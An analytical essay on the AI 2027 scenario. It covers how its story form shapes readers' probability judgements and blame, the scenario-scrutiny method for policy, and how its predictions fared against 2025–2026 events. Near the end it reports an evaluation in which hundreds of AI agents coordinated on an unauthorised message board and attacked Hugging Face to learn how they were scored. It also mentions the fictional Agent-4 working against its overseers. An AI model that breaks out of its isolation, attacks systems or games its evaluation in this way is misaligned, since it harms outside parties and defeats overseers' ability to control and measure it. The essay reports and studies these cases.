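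Marcus is stronger on how the story persuades. He points out that *AI 2027* tends to turn to politics just when readers want to know how a new system works. Readers learn little about how OpenBrain builds Agent-3, but they learn that the President and his advisers have seen it in a briefing and agree that AGI is probably close. These fictional officials know only what their authors know, yet their agreement can feel like a second opinion. A plain outline could easily have the same gap in its technical argument, but it would have no characters to distract readers from it. Marcus also notices that the language about AI starts fairly neutral and later becomes more human and emotional.

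In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun raised an objection similar to Marcus's, asking Kokotajlo whether stacking one probable event on another creates an illusion of certainty. He said yes, he does worry about that. He thinks the scenario is instructive even though it is unlikely to happen exactly as written, because he expects what happens to resemble it in many ways. His remedy is to write more scenarios, so that people see a tree of possible futures instead of a single path. The two endings were a start, and his team was already working on two more branches. He also said most readers seem to understand that the scenario is only one possibility.

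That reply deals with the multiplication of probabilities. It helps less with readers who accept that the exact story is unlikely but come away overestimating how likely the general outcome is.

### What more branches do

Adding branches to a scenario can also inflate probability estimates. In the research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about political questions such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. Collins writes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that their first probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the possibilities into detailed scenarios, with different election results, referendums, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness, and asked for the probability of each. These added up to 1.58 on average.

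Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called "foxes" because they drew on many ideas and distrusted grand theories, did worst. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, but even after people were made to scale their answers back to 1, the foxes were no more accurate. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise also raised probabilities for events that then didn't happen, and foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected.

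Scaling probabilities back to 100% can fail, as an invented example shows. An expert first gives a break-up of Canada a 20% chance. She then considers four stories in which it breaks up, each of which seems 12% likely, and three in which it holds together, each of which seems 30% likely. The total is 138%. Scaled back to 100%, the break-up stories come to about 35%. She has learned nothing new about Quebec, but her estimate has risen by about 15 percentage points because she could picture each break-up so easily.

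The same could happen to someone who reads six detailed AI disasters and two accounts in which little happens. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's remedy, but a smaller one if the extra branches include many slow, uneventful futures. Tetlock's experts also had to put a number on every branch, which readers of a website don't have to do.

Printing the numbers for them may not solve it. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They then asked how likely infection seemed, using a slider with no numbers on it that ran from 0 to 100. The 376 people in the analysis all saw the 58% figure, but the rest of the page differed:

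| What people also read | Average position of the slider |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes all the infections | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause them | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea, with a probability for each | 48 |

Naming the causes of infection made it seem more likely, as in many earlier studies, but giving each cause its own small probability made infection seem less likely. In another experiment, one group learned that a medicine gives 70% of patients a headache through one protein. A second group learned this and also that the medicine gives 0.001% of patients a headache through a second protein. The second group rated the risk lower, at 6.9 out of 10 against 7.5, although the risk described to them was very slightly higher.

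These causes were alternatives, like the branches of a tree, not steps in a chain. A tree of AI scenarios without probabilities, such as CFG's set, could therefore make disaster seem likelier than its authors believe. A tree with a small number on every branch could make it seem less likely. A team that prints both the tree and its probabilities would do well to put the total for each kind of outcome first and in the largest type, but even that might not be enough, since the people in the flea experiment had the total in front of them.

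Kokotajlo described a low-tech version to Sun. At some of his events, people each spend three hours writing a scenario. The organisers print them all and tape them to a wall, ordered from the fastest future to the slowest. Anyone who walks along the wall can see how much the writers disagree, and would find it hard to leave thinking that only one future was possible, though the wall doesn't show how likely each one is.

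### Absorbed readers

All these experiments used a few sentences at most, while *AI 2027* takes an hour or more to read. Research on longer stories has mostly measured persuasion rather than judgements of probability. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied readers' absorption in a story, which they called transportation. In the best-known story from their four experiments, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. They also marked fewer passages as seeming false. It made little difference whether Green and Brock presented the story as fact or as fiction.

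That last result bears on *AI 2027*, because a label such as "this is only one possible future" may do little to reduce the story's influence on an absorbed reader. But Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed people were and had limited success in changing it, so people who already half agreed with a story may have found it more absorbing.

The average effect of stories is modest. In a meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) found a correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it, and about 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. These figures compare a story with no story, so they don't show whether *AI 2027* persuades more than a report with the same content would. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015) compared stories with statistics in a meta-analysis of health messages. Statistics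 had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories had more influence on what people intended to do.

A critic can't assume that a story always persuades more than a report. The story form of *AI 2027* could plausibly have made it less persuasive, since many readers dismissed the scenario because it looked like science fiction. It may have made some readers overconfident and led others to ignore arguments they would have taken seriously in a dull report. An average over both groups could show almost no effect.

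### Whom readers blame

A story can also change what readers want done, even if it doesn't change their estimates. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared "episodic" television news reports, which showed individual cases such as one poor family, with "thematic" reports, which covered general conditions such as the national poverty rate and cuts to welfare programmes. He showed local residents news programmes containing one kind of report or the other, then asked them who was responsible for causing the problem and for solving it.

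Viewers were more likely to hold society and the government responsible for poverty after thematic reports, and more likely to blame poor people themselves after episodic ones. But they mostly blamed economic conditions for unemployment whichever kind of report they saw, perhaps because they already had a settled view of the issue.

Few people have a settled view of who would be to blame for an AI takeover, so how a writer tells the story might affect their judgement a good deal. A reader who reads about a committee voting 6–4 to keep using a dangerous system may want better people on the committee, while one who reads about years of small approvals may want a rule about approvals. But *AI 2027* falls somewhere between Iyengar's two types, because his episodes showed real people with faces and homes, whereas the scenario has "the President" and ten unnamed committee members.

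### Two random people

Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, thinks the vote gives readers a bleak lesson. She told Dai in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that it is odd for the choice between extinction and spreading across the galaxy to come down to "is it 6-4 or is it 4-6?", with two random people determining the fate of the universe. She also objected that the United States, China, the President, the chief executive and the public each act as a single unit, but admitted that she was being a little unfair.

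Her main complaint is that *AI 2027* makes the future look like something that happens to people. She wants readers to notice what they could do, but although she works on the effects of AI, she found nothing in the scenario that helped her decide how to act. A friend in AI safety told her that the scenario was depressing. Companies in the story just replace workers, she said, although an economy consists of people who decide whether to buy things. Jessica Dai added that people's oddities affect which products and policies they make, and that the scenario leaves these out.

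There is some tension in this criticism, because the committee vote is the one place where *AI 2027* shows human choice deciding the outcome, and it is the part Huang likes least. Her complaint makes more sense if she means leverage for the reader, since only ten people in a closed meeting have it and hardly any reader will ever be one of them. Both critics would keep the turning points. Dai found "some hidden decision points" in the story and would like the authors to explore what happens at each. Huang would refocus the story on such points, and they discussed a version in which readers could choose an action and follow its consequences. That would give the scenario more decisive moments, spread among more people.

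Dai and Huang also found the claims hard to test. Dai compared the scenario with her time in school debating, where each team built chains of events to show that the other side's policy would kill everyone. The teams had research for every link, but the conclusions were still absurd. Huang couldn't tell which parts of the story rested on the research and which were narrative detail. She also disliked getting "mixed signals", since the authors stress their record as forecasters and then say that they aren't committed to this scenario. By the end of the conversation, though, they saw that a scenario has one advantage over prediction markets, which give only a number. It shows how its authors think events are connected.

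Kokotajlo replied to Huang online, and she reported his answer to Dai. He didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doubted that the scenario would have that much influence. He said recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who already understood where things were heading. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought he underestimated his influence and should have held the scenario back until the recommendations were ready. They came out 15 months later as *AI 2040*. They rely mostly on two governments, so they still give little guidance to an ordinary researcher or voter who wants to know what to do.

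Kokotajlo takes one version of the prophecy worry more seriously. He told Sun that AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money or to justify cutting corners on safety by saying a rival would do the same, and that this "does keep me up at night a bit". Marcus makes the same criticism and calls such stories practically marketing for the companies. Kokotajlo defends *AI 2027* by saying that the companies would find another excuse without it, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. Neither offers evidence of what executives or investors did after reading it.

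Sun doubts many of the predictions in *AI 2027* but defends the format. Dai had compared the scenario to a climate scientist publishing *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about global warming, and nothing else. Sun replies that the novel was awesome and she's glad it exists. She argues that there are already plenty of policy reports, and that people need other kinds of writing to help them consider a wider range of futures. She also thinks it takes courage to publish predictions with specific dates, because anyone can later see which ones were wrong. As a journalist without deep technical training, she depends on people in the field writing things she can follow.

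She suspects the disagreement is partly about values. Some people are happy to have more ideas in circulation even if some are wrong, and others want only carefully checked ones to get attention. Experiments couldn't settle that, but they could show how much harm the wrong ideas do and whether the characters and turning points add to it.

### A fairer test

None of the experiments above used a forecast of AI takeover, and none changed who makes the decision, or whether there is a single decision, while keeping the rest of a long story the same.

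A suitable experiment would start with two short histories that end in the same takeover. In one, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect system. In the other, officials hand over authority through hundreds of small approvals. The researchers would write each history as a dated outline, as a story whose actors have titles but no thoughts, and as a story that gives the actors motives and personalities. The six texts would be about the same length, and each participant would read one.

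Before and after reading, participants would estimate the chance of an AI takeover by any route before 2040. Afterwards they would also estimate the chance of the exact story happening, say who was responsible, and divide a budget between influencing particular officials and changing general rules. The researchers would ask again a month later, since a vivid scene might influence readers more after they have forgotten the caveats.

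To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two texts (a fifth of a standard deviation), the researchers would need about 390 people for each text, or roughly 2,350 in total. The most useful comparison would be between the outline and the two stories of the same history. All three contain the same events, so if readers of the stories gave a takeover much higher odds, the difference would come from how the events were told. The budget question would show whether people who read about the vote put more money into officials, and whether they do so even when they read only a bare outline of it. Congressional staff would be better participants than students or online volunteers, but recruiting 2,350 of them would be very hard.

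## Does writing a story make the forecast better or worse?

Writing a scenario can also change the writer's beliefs, and Kokotajlo thinks the change is usually for the better. He told Collier that when a writer spells out a possibility in full, she sometimes finds it less plausible than she expected because she can't fix the plot holes. At other times, she finds that every step towards a future she had dismissed as crazy makes perfect sense. He also thinks people talk past each other when they use abstractions such as "fast takeoff", and would do better to swap stories and look for the differences.

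In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo gives an example from writing his 2021 essay. When he reached the point in the story where everyone talks to chatbots, he wondered what people would ask them. He reasoned that some would ask about the chatbots' feelings, so companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He guessed that companies would train them to repeat a dull party line, and that customers would then demand more personality.

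In 2026, Kokotajlo called this partly right. Companies did start with chatbots that denied having feelings, and later tried other approaches. But Collier pointed out that Anthropic and xAI seemed to have acted from conviction rather than in response to customers, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He also hadn't foreseen that people would post their strange conversations online and that these would become training data for later models. Writing the story led him to a good question several years early and gave him part of the answer. That part of the essay doesn't show anyone meeting or voting, so this benefit doesn't depend on having protagonists.

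Another example comes from an unpublished scenario Kokotajlo wrote while working at OpenAI. If one company starts an intelligence explosion while its rivals are a couple of months behind, the rivals can no longer expect to win by going faster, so they benefit from calling for regulation and openness. Kokotajlo says he hadn't thought of this until he gamed out the race, though an analyst might have worked it out from a table of who gains from what.

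These are one forecaster's memories of his own work. He is likely to remember the ideas that writing gave him, but he can't know what ideas he would have had if he had spent the same months on something else.

### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project has turned this habit into a test for policies. In the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The test goes roughly like this:

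1. Describe the future you expect without the policy.
2. Add the policy, and say who adopts it and when.
3. Write what happens next, one period at a time.
4. In each period, ask whether anyone could serve their own interests better by acting differently.
5. Change an assumption, for example by supposing that the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, and see whether the policy still helps.
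6. Revise the policy, and try it in other plausible worlds.

For example, a story might include a promise to retrain office workers whom AI has replaced. They might move into manual work, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The writer then has to ask how many such jobs there are, and how long automated researchers will take to solve robotics and automate the manual jobs too. If that takes a couple of years, the programme trains people for manual jobs that are about to disappear.

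The group also caught a mistake in its own plan while writing *AI 2040*. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI better than the best programmers, but noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist yet. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their current policy priorities as a result. This is better evidence for the method than Kokotajlo's recollections, because the writers had to change something they wanted. But the mistake was in the order of two events, so a plain dated outline could have exposed it just as well.

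The test seems less fair to policies that work gradually, such as legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier in *AI 2027*, but it doesn't help OpenBrain's leaders decide what to do about Agent-4, so the group considers it irrelevant unless it is part of a larger package. Liability works mainly through thousands of cautious decisions by insurers, lawyers and managers, which scenario writers usually leave out. Someone who tests the policy only at the climax will find it useless even if it would have made the climax less likely. The group partly allows for this by suggesting that supporters of a modest policy imagine a world in which it matters, then ask how far they had to contort their main scenario to reach that world.

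In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one reader thought it pointless to ask what serves each country's interests when a president acts on a whim, and mentioned tariffs and "incoherent export control policies". The author who replied said that if a plan works only when a major actor ignores its incentives, the plan's supporters should explain why that actor would do so. He didn't claim that governments always follow their incentives.

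The other reader complained that every scenario assumes, without saying so, who may decide and who can overrule them. That is true of *AI 2027*, where the Oversight Committee can restrain Agent-4 because the writers gave it that power. But a critic can at least find the assumption in a scenario, while an abstract proposal can avoid mentioning who decides at all.

The AI Futures Project admits that writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, and may become too attached to one future. It compares a scenario that passes scrutiny to a builder's blueprint, which a client can reasonably require from every bidder without promising anyone the contract.

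### What the graders counted

A plan can improve without the writer becoming better at prediction. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) checks 35 claims that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay made about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were clearly right, 9 were ambiguous or near misses, and 7 were clearly wrong. (The post's printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, which don't bring the sum to 35.) The share of clearly right claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

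The post reports an average of 1.43 points, although the yearly figures give 1.34. The grader spent about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. The review was quick and friendly, but the result is still impressive for an essay published more than a year before ChatGPT.

The grader had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, but didn't count them separately. Kokotajlo's own review is consistent with that impression. He correctly expected chatbots to lead to models that write notes to themselves, and then to agents, and he got the years roughly right. But chip factories took longer to build than he expected, and he wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet between liberals and conservatives.

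Instead, he told Collier, Elon Musk bought Twitter. Technology companies also became less willing to favour the left, and some switched sides. So a forecast with almost no characters went wrong partly because it left out what a few powerful people would do. This is only one case, and the split might not have happened anyway. But it counts against the idea that a forecaster can improve a scenario simply by removing its protagonists.

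Kokotajlo isn't certain that he was wrong about propaganda. The people who run bot farms don't publish their results, so he thinks propaganda's effect could be as large as he predicted or close to zero. A writer who predicts a diffuse process may therefore never find out whether it happened.

The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, so the team averaged within each category before averaging across categories, which gave about 0.65. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 0.75 and the median is 0.84.

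| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When a leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI can complete | On one of two curves, because the published graph contained an error | 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve, 0.66 times the pace of the published one |
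| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario gives a forecaster something to measure progress against. It covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take about 51 months, and the intelligence explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Two months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their forecasts forward again by about a year and a half. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), they had seen the length of tasks AI can complete double every four months, and coding agents had impressed them in real work.

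This method changes the speed of the plot but not the plot itself. It also doesn't work for events such as a leak, which can't be 65% complete. The team graded its other claims in prose and judged most of them to be on pace, but few of those were about events. One was the prediction that AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked it to some extent, and the team couldn't decide whether the incident counted.

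Only the last row of the table concerns who the protagonist should be, and that prediction was clearly wrong. A reader commented that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, since different companies were ahead at different things.

Forecasters who wrote no story made similar numerical errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey for the AI Digest, whose respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025. The best model reached 81%. They also predicted about half of AI companies' actual combined revenue, so the *AI 2027* team did better on revenue. The comparison is rough because the questions, dates and people differed, but it gives no sign that the story form made the numbers less accurate. There is also little reason to expect that it would, since the team did much of its quantitative research separately.

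### Trends and events

No published grading sorts a scenario's claims into trends and events and scores both by the same rule. The closest is *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* (2026), by an independent observer in Hamburg who follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 he rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead and 10 as on track, together 51% of the total. He rated another 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

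He noticed that most predictions about capabilities were late, while those about safety, security and government were early. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 was supposed to be capable of it. But skill at hacking is itself a capability, so this pattern isn't a difference between trends and events. He also rated only four of the 53 predictions as behind, which is odd if most of the capability predictions were late. Either few of the 53 are about capabilities, or he rated some of the late ones as "emerging".

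An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 had come true about a month late and noted that they were the easiest to verify.

FutureSearch's forecasters, who had worked on the timeline forecast for *AI 2027* in 2025 and were the most sceptical contributors, compared the scenario with events a year later. They found an "unnerving number of parallels" and moved their median date for superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031. In the scenario, the Pentagon starts to hire OpenBrain directly in early 2026, and the real Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. OpenBrain also keeps a dangerous model to itself, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

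Other parallels require more interpretation. FutureSearch matches the sidelining of OpenBrain's safety sympathisers with the Defense Secretary's decision in February 2026 to label an entire company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. It then observes that OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, behaved more like OpenBrain. If either company can stand for OpenBrain, the story has twice as many chances to match events.

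Suppose a scenario contains 50 details about events, and each has a 10% chance of resembling something in the news by luck. A reader should expect to find five parallels, and has about an 89% chance of finding at least three. FutureSearch's writer knows that the list isn't a score, and says he can't measure how many details were right or how close they came.

### Three episodes of 2026

The scenario's own leak and committee aren't due until October 2027, but 2026 has already produced some comparable crises.

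On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's new models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) traces the order to Amazon, which had found a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive argued in several calls with senior officials that the flaw was narrow. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model.

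This comes closest to a decisive moment, since a department issued one order on one day and could enforce it. But the officials acted on another company's warning about misuse, not on a leaked memo about a disloyal AI, and Anthropic, unlike OpenBrain, had no vote. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. A scenario writer who considered only each side's interests might never have thought of this decision.

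The public knew about the order within a day because customers had lost access. Officials let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The more lasting change came in smaller steps. In October 2026, Lawfare reported that a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models, and that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) adds that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. A story about June would naturally centre on the Friday order, although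 the unpublished framework may matter more.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

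No person decided to attack Hugging Face, and the attack was more the work of a crowd than of a ringleader, judging by METR's figures. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's copies act as one, but more than 40% of the agents in the Hugging Face case did not take part. This doesn't prove that they disagreed, since some may have been busy or never seen the relevant messages. But a writer who gave the group one mind would have had to leave out the message board that made the attack possible.

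An investigator, rather than a whistleblower, gave outsiders a detailed account the following month. The legal response took longer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Liability has therefore become part of the real events after all, although it is too early to know whether it will change what developers do.

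The third episode is ongoing. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

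Of the three, this most resembles the autumn of *AI 2027*, when worried researchers argue with their employers and a newspaper finds out. It also fits the scenario's assumption that companies will have much stronger models than the public knows about. In February, a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading thought that assumption was outdated, because new coding models were reaching customers within about a month. Unlike in the scenario, however, two companies are involved, there is no single memo, and so far nobody has made a decision. The debate could end in a vote, or in a series of postponed releases that nobody would describe as a choice.

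Three episodes are too few to show how often AI crises depend on a single decision. All three made the news, which is easier for events with a date and a victim than for slow changes. The sample should therefore favour decisive moments, but only the June order looks much like one.

### Did *AI 2027* foresee the fight over Fable?

Alexander thinks the scenario's predictions have more or less held up. In *Introducing Plan A*, published just over a week after Fable 5 returned, he credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026 and "something like the fight over Fable".

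The evidence supports him on coding agents. The scenario describes coding AIs in 2025 that take instructions and make substantial changes on their own, and the team graded that passage as fairly accurate. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million. The team did overestimate how much AI would speed up AI research as a whole. But the coding-agent prediction is about a trend, and the scenario's record on trends was already good.

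On the fight over Fable, Alexander's footnote quotes an Astral Codex Ten post he wrote five days after the scenario came out, speaking only for himself. He argued that AI would frighten people with hacking before it did so with biological weapons, and that there would then be "intense pressure for government to step in". He expected officials to treat AI companies rather like uranium miners, without fully nationalising them.

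That is a good account of why something like the June order might happen, but it doesn't include an agency, a legal power or a date. He also expected the pressure to fall on open-source models, whereas the June order applied to a model that only Anthropic could run. His account therefore deserves credit for describing a mechanism, but not for predicting the turning point. Understanding the causes of an event may well be more useful than predicting it.

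The footnote leaves out another passage from the same post. Under the heading "Ten people on the inside", Alexander wrote that if AI progressed very fast, its safety would depend on company insiders. He added that the national security state could object too, but "it doesn't seem like the sort of thing they would do". In June 2026 the government did object, on national security grounds. It would be harsh to call this a failed prediction, since he was writing about a full intelligence explosion, but the other passage counts as a successful one only on an equally generous reading.

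### Rules for grading an event

To avoid such arguments, graders need to settle a prediction's wording before the outcome is known. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, has graded 69 of them since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That makes 48% fully right, compared with 54% for Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, but the figures aren't comparable because the essay's 35 claims include one as vague as "the hype is building". Another useful rule is to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) does when it grades a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027 without telling a story.

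The leak in *AI 2027* could become a claim that, by 31 December 2027, a major newspaper will publish an internal document in which employees of a leading AI company say its newest model is working against them. The graders would have to decide beforehand whether a report based on interviews counts, and whether to use the scenario's original date or the later one that its slower pace implies. Otherwise the team could be right in either year.

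The forecasters would then have to give a probability. A standard way to score it is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives the leak a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. *AI 2027* attaches no such numbers to its leak or its vote. Treating each as a prediction made with 100% confidence would be unfair to a team that has always called the exact story unlikely.

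Graders should also list important events that the scenario leaves out. Otherwise, a writer who never imagined a government withdrawing a model from sale loses no points when one does. For each event, graders could record who triggered it, who made the formal decision, and whether the decision still stood three months later. The last item would distinguish the June order from a lasting turning point. Slow changes need a measure that somebody will publish, such as the share of company purchases that AI agents make without human approval.

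None of this would show how the story form affects the forecast unless other forecasters with similar beliefs predicted the same events from a plain outline. If one group got 50% of its yes-or-no predictions right and the other 70%, graders would need about 93 independent predictions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Hamburg tracker lists only 53 predictions of all kinds from *AI 2027*, so the test would require several scenarios by several teams.
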